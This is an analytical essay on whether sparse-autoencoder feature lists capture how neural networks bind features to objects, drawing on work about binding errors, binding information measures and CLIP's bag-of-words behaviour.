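# Do Binding Errors Show That Feature Lists Describe Neural Networks Accurately?

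## The objection from binding and the reply from binding errors

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Much recent work in the field produces feature lists. A feature list records which properties of the input the network represents at one moment, and perhaps how strongly, but not how those properties go together. Critics object that such a list leaves out binding, the representation of which properties belong to the same object. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued about binding in the brain for decades, and the objection applies to neural networks too, because two different scenes can contain the same properties. One reply is that networks often attach a property to the wrong object, so a list without groupings may omit little that they represent.

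### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a row of numbers, the activation vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red, a dog's snout or a mention of a particular city. Researchers usually take it to be a direction in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Two features with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ therefore give the vector $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. For example, in word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to single words, subtracting the vector for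 "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" but admit that a satisfactory one is hard to find.

A layer with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a large network seems to need far more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network gives its features slightly overlapping directions so that more of them fit. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time, because overlapping features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. In one example, a network had five features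 and only two dimensions. When all five features were often active, it represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features became rare, it began to fit in extra ones at overlapping angles. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how far these results would generalise to real networks.

If features overlap in this way, looking at single units of the network will not reveal them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler model that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the vector $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which yields a strength $f_i(x)$ for every dictionary entry $i$. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as

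$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to entry $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty drives most of the strengths to zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial language model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or a piece of a word). One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as in text, though they had trained the autoencoder on text alone. The active entries for a token, with their labels and strengths, make up a feature list. Such a list is incomplete even apart from the problem of binding,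 because the rebuilt vectors left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

### Two scenes with one list

An image of a red square and a blue circle has the same feature list as an image of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square, circle. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) use this pair in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* to explain why an observer has to bind features at all. The ambiguity is already present in the vector sum, since the four feature directions add up to the same total in any order. Recording the strength of each feature would distinguish the images only by luck, for instance if one object were much larger and raised the strengths of both its features.

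The example depends on a compositional code, in which the same vector for "red" is used for every red thing. A conjunctive code has a separate element for each combination, so a list drawn from it would contain "red square" in one case and "blue square" in the other, and the ambiguity would not arise. However, a conjunctive code needs many more elements. Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 elements in a compositional code and 64 in a conjunctive one, and a third property with eight values raises the counts to 24 and 512. A conjunctive code also lacks the main benefit of shared features, which is that whatever a network learns about red things applies at once to new red things.

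*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this ambiguity by describing each scene in two ways. The feature code $F$ has one entry for every possible feature, set to 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. The object code $O$ has one entry for every possible object, meaning a particular combination of features. Anyone who knows $O$ can work out $F$, but not the reverse. The uncertainty about $O$ that remains once $F$ is known, written $H(O \mid F)$, is the ambiguity of a bare feature list. For the two images above it is one bit, if they are the only candidates and equally likely. It grows quickly with the number of features, and Huang and colleagues put it at 47.73 bits for images in which seven colours and seven shapes all occur.

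They then define conditional binding information, $I(O; Z \mid F)$, as the part of this uncertainty that the network's representation $Z$ resolves. A list of which features are present resolves none of it, by construction. In these terms, the further $I(O; Z \mid F)$ is above zero in a network, the more a feature list for that network omits, so the size of the omission has to be measured.

### The objection

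Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, use the ambiguity to criticize the search for features. They grant that sparse autoencoders and similar methods have had impressive success, but argue that this success is incomplete until researchers understand relational composition, which is how networks combine feature vectors to represent relationships. In their example, adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives a reasonable description of a scene that contains both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. They observe that most computer programs use data structures far more complex than a set or a "bag" of items, and that it would be odd to assume without checking that neural networks do not.

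A single vector can carry the missing structure. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that represents the ordered pair $(x, y)$ as $Ax + By$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices that act as slots. If the square goes into slot $A$ and the circle into slot $B$, the vector for the first image contains $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{blue}$, the vector for the second contains $A\,\text{blue}$ and $B\,\text{red}$, and the two are no longer the same. One can check whether the square is red by taking the inner product of the whole vector with $A\,\text{red}$.

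A sparse autoencoder would probably recover $A\,\text{red}$ and $B\,\text{red}$ as separate dictionary entries, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. An analyst who works out that these are the same colour in two slots can reconstruct the scene, but labelling both "red" produces the ambiguous list again. In that case the loss comes from the labelling, not the autoencoder. Other kinds of binding might not appear in the dictionary at all. If a network marks items that belong together with matching binding tags, and the tags have no content of their own, they may not form any stable pattern for an autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas call such inaccessible information "dark matter". They present all of this as conjecture, worked out for idealised cases. They also leave open whether real networks compose features at all, and the reply from binding errors depends on that question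 being open.

Chalmers (2025) makes a related criticism from the philosophy of mind. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he wants interpretability to recover propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. A sparse autoencoder attached to a running model would provide what he calls feature logging, a list of the active features at every step. He considers this a step in the right direction but thinks the method is better suited to concepts than to propositions. A dictionary may have separate entries for Australia and hot, but it cannot have an entry for every proposition its concepts could form, so an interpreter still needs a way to tell when the two combine into the proposition that Australia is hot. In his starkest example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, which might be representing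 either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

That case is a little unfair to feature lists, because an entry for negation would distinguish the two. But when the system represents one thing to do and another to avoid, the list does not show which of them the negation applies to. Chalmers also worries that a list of concepts may not show whether a system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. Binding errors have no bearing on this worry, because the fact that a model confuses the colours of two shapes is no evidence that it confuses its goals with its beliefs.

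According to Wattenberg and Viégas, Fodor and Pylyshyn made this complaint in 1988, when they argued that neural networks are inherently limited in expressing complex, directed relations. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) blamed a lack of binding for networks' failure to generalise as people do. They use "superposition catastrophe" to mean confusing a red apple and a green pear with a green apple and a red pear, which is different from superposition in the sense of storing more features than a layer has dimensions. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, which reverse-engineers a two-layer network, starts from the premise that nobody yet knows whether sparse autoencoders recover the representations that tie Alice to Paris and Bob to London when a model reads where each lives.

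### The reply

No author seems to have defended the whole reply in print, and what follows is a reconstruction. Huang and colleagues come nearest to one of its steps when they write that "we may believe that there is not much binding information" in vision models, given how commonly these models attribute features to the wrong objects. They raise the thought in order to test it. Set out in full, the argument would run:

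1. Neural networks often misbind, which is to say that they report real features in wrong combinations.
2. These are the errors one would expect from a network that represents the features of a scene but not their grouping.
3. A description of a network's state need contain only what the network represents.
4. A feature list therefore omits little.

Examples of misbinding are easy to find. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case in which a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in text, had to describe one cell in a grid of figures. It reported a triangle with an X inside, combining elements of that cell and the one next to it. People make similar mistakes. When they must answer quickly or have too much to attend to, they may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction.

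The kind of mistake matters as much as its frequency. Someone who had to describe the image from only the list "red, blue, square, circle" would never mention green or a triangle, but might well call the red square blue. A network that had lost the features themselves would instead name colours that appear nowhere in the image. If networks mostly recombine features that are in the image, their errors are the kind we would expect from a feature list.

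The example of a blurred photograph supports the premise about description, since a description of the photograph should not supply detail that the photograph lacks. By the same standard, an account that assigned every colour to its shape would be false of a network that has no such assignment. If the reply worked, it would therefore answer Wattenberg and Viégas directly, because the structure they find missing from the list would also be missing from the network.

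In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) collected a good deal of evidence for misbinding. They infer from it only that the models use compositional codes, because a network with a dedicated element for each combination of features would have no separate features to mix up. This supports one part of the reply, that several objects share features, but it does not show that the network has no representation of which features belong together.

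### What the reply takes for granted

Inferring a missing representation from a wrong answer assumes that the error reflects information missing inside the network, but a wrong answer can have other causes. A vision transformer, the usual kind of image network, divides an image into small regions and keeps a vector for each, called a patch token. Many systems then summarise the image in one pooled vector. The information about which colour goes with which shape could survive in the patch tokens but be lost in the pooled vector. It could also survive in both without being used to produce the answer. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether the image network lacks this information or whether pooling the patch tokens destroys it.

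Researchers who have looked inside models disagree about what causes the errors, and the disagreement matters for the reply. Assouel and colleagues trace them to failures of a spatial indexing scheme that vision-language models use to keep objects apart. If they are right, the network does represent grouping whenever the scheme works, and a list without grouping leaves out something real. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), which examines the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, attributes the errors to misdirected attention among objects whose representations partly overlap. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, blame superposition. They find that single neurons in the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, respond to several features at once, and they argue that this hinders binding. Their explanation would complicate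 the reply, because a sparse autoencoder is designed to separate overlapping features, and its list could therefore make the features look more distinct than they are in the state the network uses to produce an answer.

A defender might respond that information a network never uses does not count as represented. This position is defensible, but it requires evidence about what the network uses. A probe, a small model that reads a property from a network's activations, can establish that grouping can be decoded. Huang and colleagues caution that their probes do not establish that the model uses it. Showing that it does requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation and observes what happens to the output.

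The reply also assumes that error rates are close to what we would expect from a feature list alone. Someone who had only the list would have to guess between the two images of the square and the circle, and would be wrong half the time. A network that confused them one time in ten would still misbind regularly, but it would have to be using information that the list lacks. Reports that models "often" misbind are therefore not enough to support the reply. Evidence that errors increase as scenes become more crowded is not enough either, since a network that represented grouping imperfectly would show the same trend.

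Finally, the reply assumes that results from the tested models hold for others. The commercial multimodal models that Campbell and colleagues tested were GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. All of these have successors, and the researchers could not inspect their internal representations. The errors and the feature lists also come from different models and different kinds of input. Templeton and colleagues built their dictionary by running text through Claude 3 Sonnet, whereas the errors above come from models processing images. A model might misbind features in a crowded picture and still track without error who lives in which city. In that case, the reply would defend a feature list for images but not one for text.

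## What different kinds of feature list predict

A feature list can cover a whole scene or one small part of it, and can record more or less about each feature. These choices determine whether the two images of the square and the circle get the same list. The critics' example assumes the least detailed kind of list, whereas the lists that sparse autoencoders produce in practice usually describe one token at a time. A binding error may therefore match what one list predicts and be evidence against another.

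### Four kinds of list

A whole-scene set records only which features occur somewhere in the input. A counted list also gives each feature a number, either how many objects have it or how strongly it is active. A network produces counts if it adds up the features of every object, as in the vector sums that Wattenberg and Viégas start from. A red square, a red circle and a blue square would then give "red" and "square" a weight of two each.

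A per-token list keeps a separate set of features for each token or image patch. A tagged list is a per-token list that also records each token's binding tag. Matching tags indicate that tokens belong together.

| List | Entries for a red square and a blue circle | Different for a blue square and a red circle? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-scene set | red, blue, square, circle | No |
| Counted list | red 1, blue 1, square 1, circle 1 | No |
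| Per-token list | left patch: red, square; right patch: blue, circle | Yes, if an object's features share a patch |
| Tagged list | red (tag 1), square (tag 1), blue (tag 2), circle (tag 2) | Yes |

The table assumes separate entries for colours and shapes. If the entries are conjunctive, such as "red square", even a single set for the whole scene records which colour goes with which shape. Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations* that a linear probe would find "red" in such a code, although the code has no feature for red. A list built from such probes would lose the pairings that the code keeps. A sparse autoencoder could also lose some pairings. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that combinations are rarer than their parts, so a dictionary might have entries for "inspiring" and "architecture" but none for "inspiring architecture".

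Per-token lists represent binding by location. If "red" and "square" are both active on an image patch that covers only one object, both features belong to that object. This works less directly in text, where the colour and shape in "the red square" are different tokens. The list for "square" will include red only if earlier layers have copied the colour there.

The choice of token also matters. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of seven boxes. Its probes indicate that Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, does not encode the overall state of the boxes in the final token's vector. A feature list for that token alone would omit the overall state, but this would be little evidence about what the model encodes at earlier tokens.

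Other relations lie between tokens and appear in no single token's list. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a finding about BERT, an early transformer language model, in which the vectors $t_i$ and $t_j$ of two words satisfy

$$\lVert Mt_i - Mt_j \rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j)$$

where $M$ is a fixed matrix and $d$ is the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree. Anyone who wants to know which words go together must compare the vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training dictionaries on the differences between tokens for this reason.

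Binding tags also need a comparison between tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and then asked where one of them lives. They propose that the vector for a name or a country is the sum of its content and a tag:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

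Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the pair number. Alice and France carry the tags for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand carry the tags for pair 1. Swapping the two countries' tags makes the model swap its answers.

Because the tags are added to the content, they work only while the tokens stay apart. The four vectors sum to

$$f_E(\text{Alice}) + f_E(\text{Bob}) + f_A(\text{France}) + f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_E(0) + b_E(1) + b_A(0) + b_A(1)$$

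and the total is the same if Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France. A list drawn from this sum would contain every tag and still not give the pairing. Wattenberg and Viégas's slots do survive summation, because multiplying "red" by a slot's matrix changes the direction of "red" itself.

Per-token and tagged lists also predict binding errors in particular circumstances, such as when one patch covers parts of two objects or when two objects have similar tags. Feng and Steinhardt found that the closer together two tags are, the less well a model distinguishes them. A binding error that occurs only under such conditions is therefore poor evidence for a whole-scene set.

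### What a whole-scene set predicts

Suppose a scene has $n$ objects, and no two share a colour or shape. The first colour could go with any of $n$ shapes, the second with any of the remaining $n-1$, and so on, so $n!$ pairings fit the set. If they are equally likely, the set leaves $\log_2 n!$ bits of uncertainty, and a guess has a 1 in $n!$ chance of describing the whole scene correctly. For two objects, that is one bit and a 50% chance. For five objects, there are 120 pairings, which gives 6.9 bits and a chance below 1%.

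The expected score is higher if the experimenter marks each object separately. A guesser who pairs the colours and shapes of $n$ objects at random, using each once, has a $1/n$ chance of matching each colour to its own shape, and so gets one object right on average, whatever the number of objects. With five objects that is one in five, and 44 of the 120 possible pairings get every object wrong. Such a guesser also cannot get exactly one object wrong, because giving one colour the wrong shape leaves another colour without its own. If a model describes four objects correctly and misdescribes the fifth, it has repeated a feature or named one that is not there, so random pairing does not explain the mistake.

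The set's clearest prediction concerns a two-way swap test, in which a model sees one of two images with exchanged colours and has to say which it is. Suppose the pairing is available on a fraction $p$ of trials and the model guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 2a - 1$$

A model that misbinds on one trial in ten has an accuracy of 90%, which gives $p = 0.8$. It had the pairing on about 80% of trials and guessed on the other 20%, and half of those guesses were right. With $k$ equally likely answers and accuracy $a$, the same reasoning gives $p = (a - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$.

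The formula treats the pairing as either fully available or absent. A model might instead have weak evidence on every trial that favors the correct pairing 90% of the time. Its accuracy would be the same, but it would have about 0.53 bits of information about the pairing per trial, compared with 0.8 bits in the all-or-nothing case. Both figures are well above the zero bits that a whole-scene set provides. Accuracy reliably below 50% would also count against the set, because a network with no information about the pairing would be right about half the time.

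Scoring the images in pairs also removes the effect of a preference for one answer. If a network's internal state is identical for both images, and the same state always produces the same output, the network will give both images the same answer and get exactly one right in every pair. Independent random guesses would get both right a quarter of the time.

### How counts can pass for binding

Many apparent tests of binding do not use swapped pairs. In one visual search task that Campbell and colleagues gave to vision-language models, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, and half of the images contained it. An image with both kinds of distractor contains red, green, L and T whether or not the target is present, so the whole-scene set predicts 50% accuracy.

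A counted list is enough to solve the task perfectly. Each green T adds one to the greens and one to the Ts, each red L adds to neither, and the target, a green L, adds only to the greens. Greens therefore outnumber Ts when the target is present and equal them otherwise. The version with three-dimensional objects has the same flaw. Its target is a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so reds outnumber cubes only when the target is present.

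A network could make this comparison by subtracting the total strength of "T" from the total strength of "green", without representing any individual object. If the strengths were noisy, and the noise grew with the number of objects, a difference of one would be harder to detect among 50 distractors than among four. Accuracy would then fall as distractors were added. It would stay high when the target had a colour of its own, because one green object among only red ones changes the count of greens from zero to one. Campbell and colleagues found both results in their models. They attribute the pattern to interference between objects, which may well be right, but the task cannot distinguish interference from noisy counting.

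Research on animals has faced the same difficulty. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe a task in which an animal sees two items that are either the same or different and has to pick another pair with the same relation. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal could reason about the relation. Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to how varied the set of items was, which doesn't require such reasoning.

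Swapped pairs rule out solutions based on feature counts alone, because exchanging the colours of two objects leaves every count unchanged. The search task could be fixed the same way. The experimenter would take an image without the target, a green L, and replace one red L and one green T with a green L and a red T. The numbers of reds, greens, Ls and Ts would stay the same, so only the pairing of colour and shape would reveal the green L.

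### Measuring the information a list leaves out

The definitions of Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to a network's internal state. Binding information is the amount that a representation $Z$ reveals about the object code $O$, the record of which combinations of features occur in a scene:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

$H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects before one looks at the representation, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. This quantity gives credit for recognising features, since a representation that reveals only that red is present already excludes every scene without a red object. The conditional form removes that credit by taking the feature code $F$ as known:

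$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction is valid because the object code determines the feature code, so the information $Z$ carries about $F$ is part of the information it carries about $O$. Dividing the result by $H(O \mid F)$ gives the share of the uncertainty about $O$ given $F$ that the representation removes.

Huang and colleagues estimate these quantities by training probes to predict the two codes. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so an imperfect probe underestimates $I(O;Z)$. The conditional form is the difference between two such estimates, so it can be too high or too low. If the probe for features is the worse of the two, the method subtracts too little and overstates binding.

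Their baseline $F$ records only which features are present in the whole scene, so any information about the objects that comes from feature counts is included in the binding score. Suppose two colours and two shapes are all present and a scene may contain any number of distinct objects. Seven object codes fit: two with two objects, four with three and one with all four. Feature counts identify every code except the two with two objects, which differ only in how colours and shapes are paired. If the seven codes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2.81 bits and counts resolve 2.52 of them. A representation with perfect counts and no pairings would therefore score 90% on the normalised measure.

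The varying number of objects also explains why Huang and colleagues get 47.73 bits for seven colours and seven shapes. If each colour went with exactly one shape, there would be $7!$ possible pairings, or 12.3 bits. Their scenes can contain up to 24 objects, with many in the same colour, so most of the uncertainty is about how many objects there are and which features they share.

Counts still matter considerably in Huang and colleagues' main dataset, where every image has 18 distinct objects in six colours and six shapes. The feature code leaves 32.9 bits unresolved. A calculation from the dataset's design suggests that exact counts of each colour and shape would resolve roughly 20 of these bits, or about 60%. That is more than the 42% they recovered from one image network's pooled vector, but less than the 94% they recovered from its patch tokens. The pooled vector may still encode real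 pairings of colour and shape, but the 42% figure is not enough to show that it does. Comparison with a baseline that included counts would be a better test.

### Faithful to what is encoded or to what is used

A feature list can be faithful to what a network encodes, meaning that it omits nothing recoverable from the activations, or to what the network uses, meaning that it omits nothing that affects the output. A list without pairings might be faithful only in the second sense, if the pairings were recoverable but did not affect the output.

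Vegner and colleagues draw a closely related distinction for systematicity, the capacity by which someone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus". They distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns what a model does, from representational systematicity, which concerns how its internal states are built. On their view, a model that fails a well-designed test may lack the structured representation, or it may have one but be unable to use it, for example because a later component does not preserve the structure before it reaches the output. We cannot tell which from behaviour alone. Success on a badly designed test, such as a search task that a model can solve using counts, also does not show whether the representation is structured.

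Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which the second explanation was correct. A transformer learned a task that required it to recombine several hidden variables. The experimenters could decode these variables from its activations, but the model did not use them on tasks unlike those in its training, and it failed those tasks. It succeeded only when the experimenters added a network that took the decoded variables as an explicit input. A feature list without these variables would have described the original model's behaviour on the new tasks well enough, but it would have omitted information in the activations.

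Judging a feature list by what a layer encodes can set too demanding a standard. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer of a deterministic network can contain more binding information than the layer before it, or than the image itself. The pixels of a clear image fix which colour goes with which shape, so the input already encodes the pairing in this sense. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover it from an early layer that has not begun to identify objects. Anyone who claims that a list omits something the network has worked out therefore needs to specify how simple the probe must be and which layer it reads.

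If a feature list is judged by whether it captures what the model uses, the result depends on the task. A model may ignore which colour goes with which shape when asked which colours are in a picture, but need those pairings when asked for the colour of the square. A list that omits the pairings would then be accurate for the first question but not the second.

The reply from binding errors is that a description need contain only what the network represents, but "represents" could mean "encodes" or "uses". Errors are evidence about what the network uses, and only on the trials where they occur. If a model scores 90% on a swap test and the guessing correction holds, a list without pairings accurately describes what the model used on about one trial in five.

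## Image and text embedding models: is binding absent or only unread?

The best case for the reply from binding errors is CLIP, OpenAI's caption-matching model. CLIP turns an image into one pooled vector and a caption into another, then compares the two to score how well they match. Swapping the colours of two objects in the caption hardly changes the score, as we would expect if each vector encoded only a set of features for the whole scene. But the vectors could still contain binding information that the comparison doesn't use.

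### How CLIP scores a caption

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which produce vectors of the same length. The score for an image $I$ and a caption $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$s(I,T) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

During training, CLIP scores every image in a batch against every caption and learns to raise the scores of the true pairs relative to the rest. To choose between captions for a new image, one picks the caption with the highest score. The image and text encoders run separately and each produces a single vector, so the score can reflect only what those two vectors contain.

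Suppose that $I_1$ shows a red square and a blue circle, $I_2$ shows a blue square and a red circle, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the matching captions. If all four vectors have length one, CLIP's total preference for the right captions over the wrong ones is

$$[s(I_1,T_1) - s(I_1,T_2)] + [s(I_2,T_2) - s(I_2,T_1)] = \big(f(I_1)-f(I_2)\big)\cdot\big(g(T_1)-g(T_2)\big)$$

This is zero if either encoder gives both of its inputs the same vector. It is also zero if both encoders distinguish their inputs, but in directions at right angles to each other. In that second case, each vector contains the pairing, but the score does not reflect it. A caption-matching test gives the same result in both cases.

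### The bag-of-words results

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known case against CLIP. A bag of words is a text with its word order removed. The paper's benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 test cases, most of them built from annotated photographs. The attribution test has 28,748 cases, each with a photograph, a correct caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a caption with the attributes swapped. The relation test has 23,937 cases, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse".

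CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of the attribution cases, where guessing gives 50%. Corrected for guessing between two options, that score implies the pairing was available on about 24% of trials. BLIP reached 88% and X-VLM 87%, which correspond to 76% and 74% of trials, so a feature list without pairings described those two models poorly even in 2022. BLIP was less accurate on relations, scoring 66% on spatial ones and 56% on verbs.

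CLIP's 62% may even overstate its ability to bind attributes to objects. A caption about an open cat and a crouched door is odd whatever the photograph shows, so a text encoder that gave unusual captions a lower score would gain some points without binding anything in the image. Tests of word order, in which a model chooses between a caption and four scrambled versions of it, have the same problem. CLIP scored 46% on captions from one photograph collection and 59% on another. A strict bag-of-words model would have scored 20%, but a preference for normal English could account for the difference.

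Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the failures to the training task. When they scrambled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, most models still found the right image for a caption nearly as often as before. A typical training batch contains few captions that use the same words in different arrangements, so a model can do well without learning which words go together. The researchers therefore continued CLIP's training with harder batches, adding a copy of each caption with nouns, adjectives or other parts swapped, and images very similar to the originals. The resulting model, NegCLIP, improved from 62% to 71% on attribution, from 63% to 81% on relations, and from 46% to 86% and 59% to 91% on the two tests of word order. Attribution improved least, and even that gain may not all come from better binding. The swapped captions never had a matching image, so the model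 could have learned to give strange captions lower scores in general.

Computer-generated scenes avoid this difficulty, because a purple cube is no stranger in them than a grey one. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) used such scenes, each with two objects, in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) describe the design and object to part of it in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. Each candidate caption describes only one object. For an image of a yellow sphere and a red cube, the captions might be "yellow sphere", "yellow cube", "red sphere", "blue cube" and "purple cylinder". Koishigarina and colleagues argue that if a model was trained to prefer captions that cover the whole picture, "yellow cube" could match better than "yellow sphere" because it draws on both objects. The choice of captions would then be the cause of the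 error.

Lewis and colleagues also withheld some combinations of colour and shape from training, so a model might see brown things and cubes but never a brown cube. After further training on the remaining scenes, their version of CLIP scored 0.25% on the withheld combinations. Someone with only the feature list would be right about a third of the time, because three of the five captions fit the list and one of those is correct. If the score comes from short lists like this one, the model was consistently rejecting the correct caption rather than guessing among captions it could not tell apart, perhaps because that combination had never been correct in training. The result shows that CLIP did not extend binding to new combinations, but it is weak evidence about whether CLIP bound the combinations it had seen.

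### Probing the two vectors separately

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether the pairing is missing from the vectors or only from the comparison. They first repeated the caption test with exchanged attributes on three sets of computer-generated images, with two objects per image. CLEVR has coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, while PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE have coloured or textured animals. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE. The researchers then trained linear probes separately on the image vectors and the caption vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube, in any scene that contained one. The test scenes paired coloured objects that did not appear together in the training scenes.

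On CLEVR, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. On PUG:SPARE, they were right 95% and 100% of the time. Results on PUG:SPARE are more reliable than those on PUG:SPAR because Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove a shortcut. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe could predict an animal's attribute from its position.

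They compare these results with a chance level of 12%, for eight colours, but a probe could beat that without knowing which colour belongs to which object. Knowing only that a PUG:SPARE image contains red, blue, a zebra and a lion, one could guess the zebra's colour correctly half the time. In CLEVR the two objects share a colour in one scene out of eight, so the feature list alone would give 56%. The probes exceed both baselines by a wide margin. After correcting for guessing, their 95% accuracy on PUG:SPARE means that they could recover the pairing on about 90% of trials, using the same kind of image vector with which CLIP scored 50% on the captions.

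Koishigarina and colleagues also tried to build a true bag of words for comparison. They reset CLIP's encoders to random values and trained them only to report which colours were present. Probes on the resulting vectors reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, below CLIP's figures but above the 56% that colours alone would allow. Training a network to name colours evidently did not make it discard the pairings, particularly in text. If so, we can't assume that a network's vectors contain only what its training task required.

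They also cite a visual search task as evidence. A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors had to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. As in Campbell and colleagues' versions, feature counts are enough to solve this task. A linear probe can subtract one count from another, so the result is not evidence of binding.

### A linear correction

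If both vectors contain the pairing but in unrelated directions, it should be possible to fix the comparison without changing either encoder. Koishigarina and colleagues did this by inserting a matrix $A$ into the score:

$$s_A(I,T) = f(I)^\top A\, g(T)$$

They started $A$ at the identity, which leaves the score unchanged, and trained it on images with both their true captions and captions with the attributes swapped, keeping CLIP's own parameters fixed. With this correction, which they call LABCLIP, accuracy on new pairs of objects rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with CLIP's 428 million parameters.

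Before the correction, the weights of the image probes and the caption probes had a cosine similarity of 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, so the two encoders represented the same pairing in nearly unrelated directions. As expected, the similarity rose after the correction, to 0.75 and 0.65. This is good evidence that, in two-object scenes, CLIP fails mostly in comparing the image and text embeddings, because a matrix applied to $g(T)$ cannot separate two captions that have the same vector.

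LABCLIP's correction raised attribution accuracy on ARO's photographs only from 63% to 69%. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, from 56% to 46%. On Lewis and colleagues' data, LABCLIP scored 1.29% when some combinations of colour and shape were withheld from training. The directions that the matrix lines up appear to be specific to the combinations in its training data.

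### How the pairing is stored

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied how the pooled vectors encode the pairing. They found that the vector for a two-object scene is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object. They estimated each object's vector by averaging over scenes that contain it. Sums of these averages explained up to 92% of the variance in CLIP's caption vectors and up to 84% in its image vectors. They also edited a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. On CLEVR, the edited vector was always closest to that of a scene with the intended objects.

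If an object's vector were only the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, exchanging two objects' colours would leave the scene's vector unchanged. CLIP's vectors mostly fit this description. Sums of feature vectors alone explained up to 84% of the variance for captions and 71% for images, and including the objects added only about ten percentage points. Nearly all the information about which colour goes with which shape is in that small addition. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the feature vectors from each image vector, a linear probe could identify the features in only 5% of scenes, down from 94%, but it could still identify the objects in 85%, down from 96%. A feature list could therefore account for most of the variance in CLIP's vectors and still omit the part that identifies the objects.

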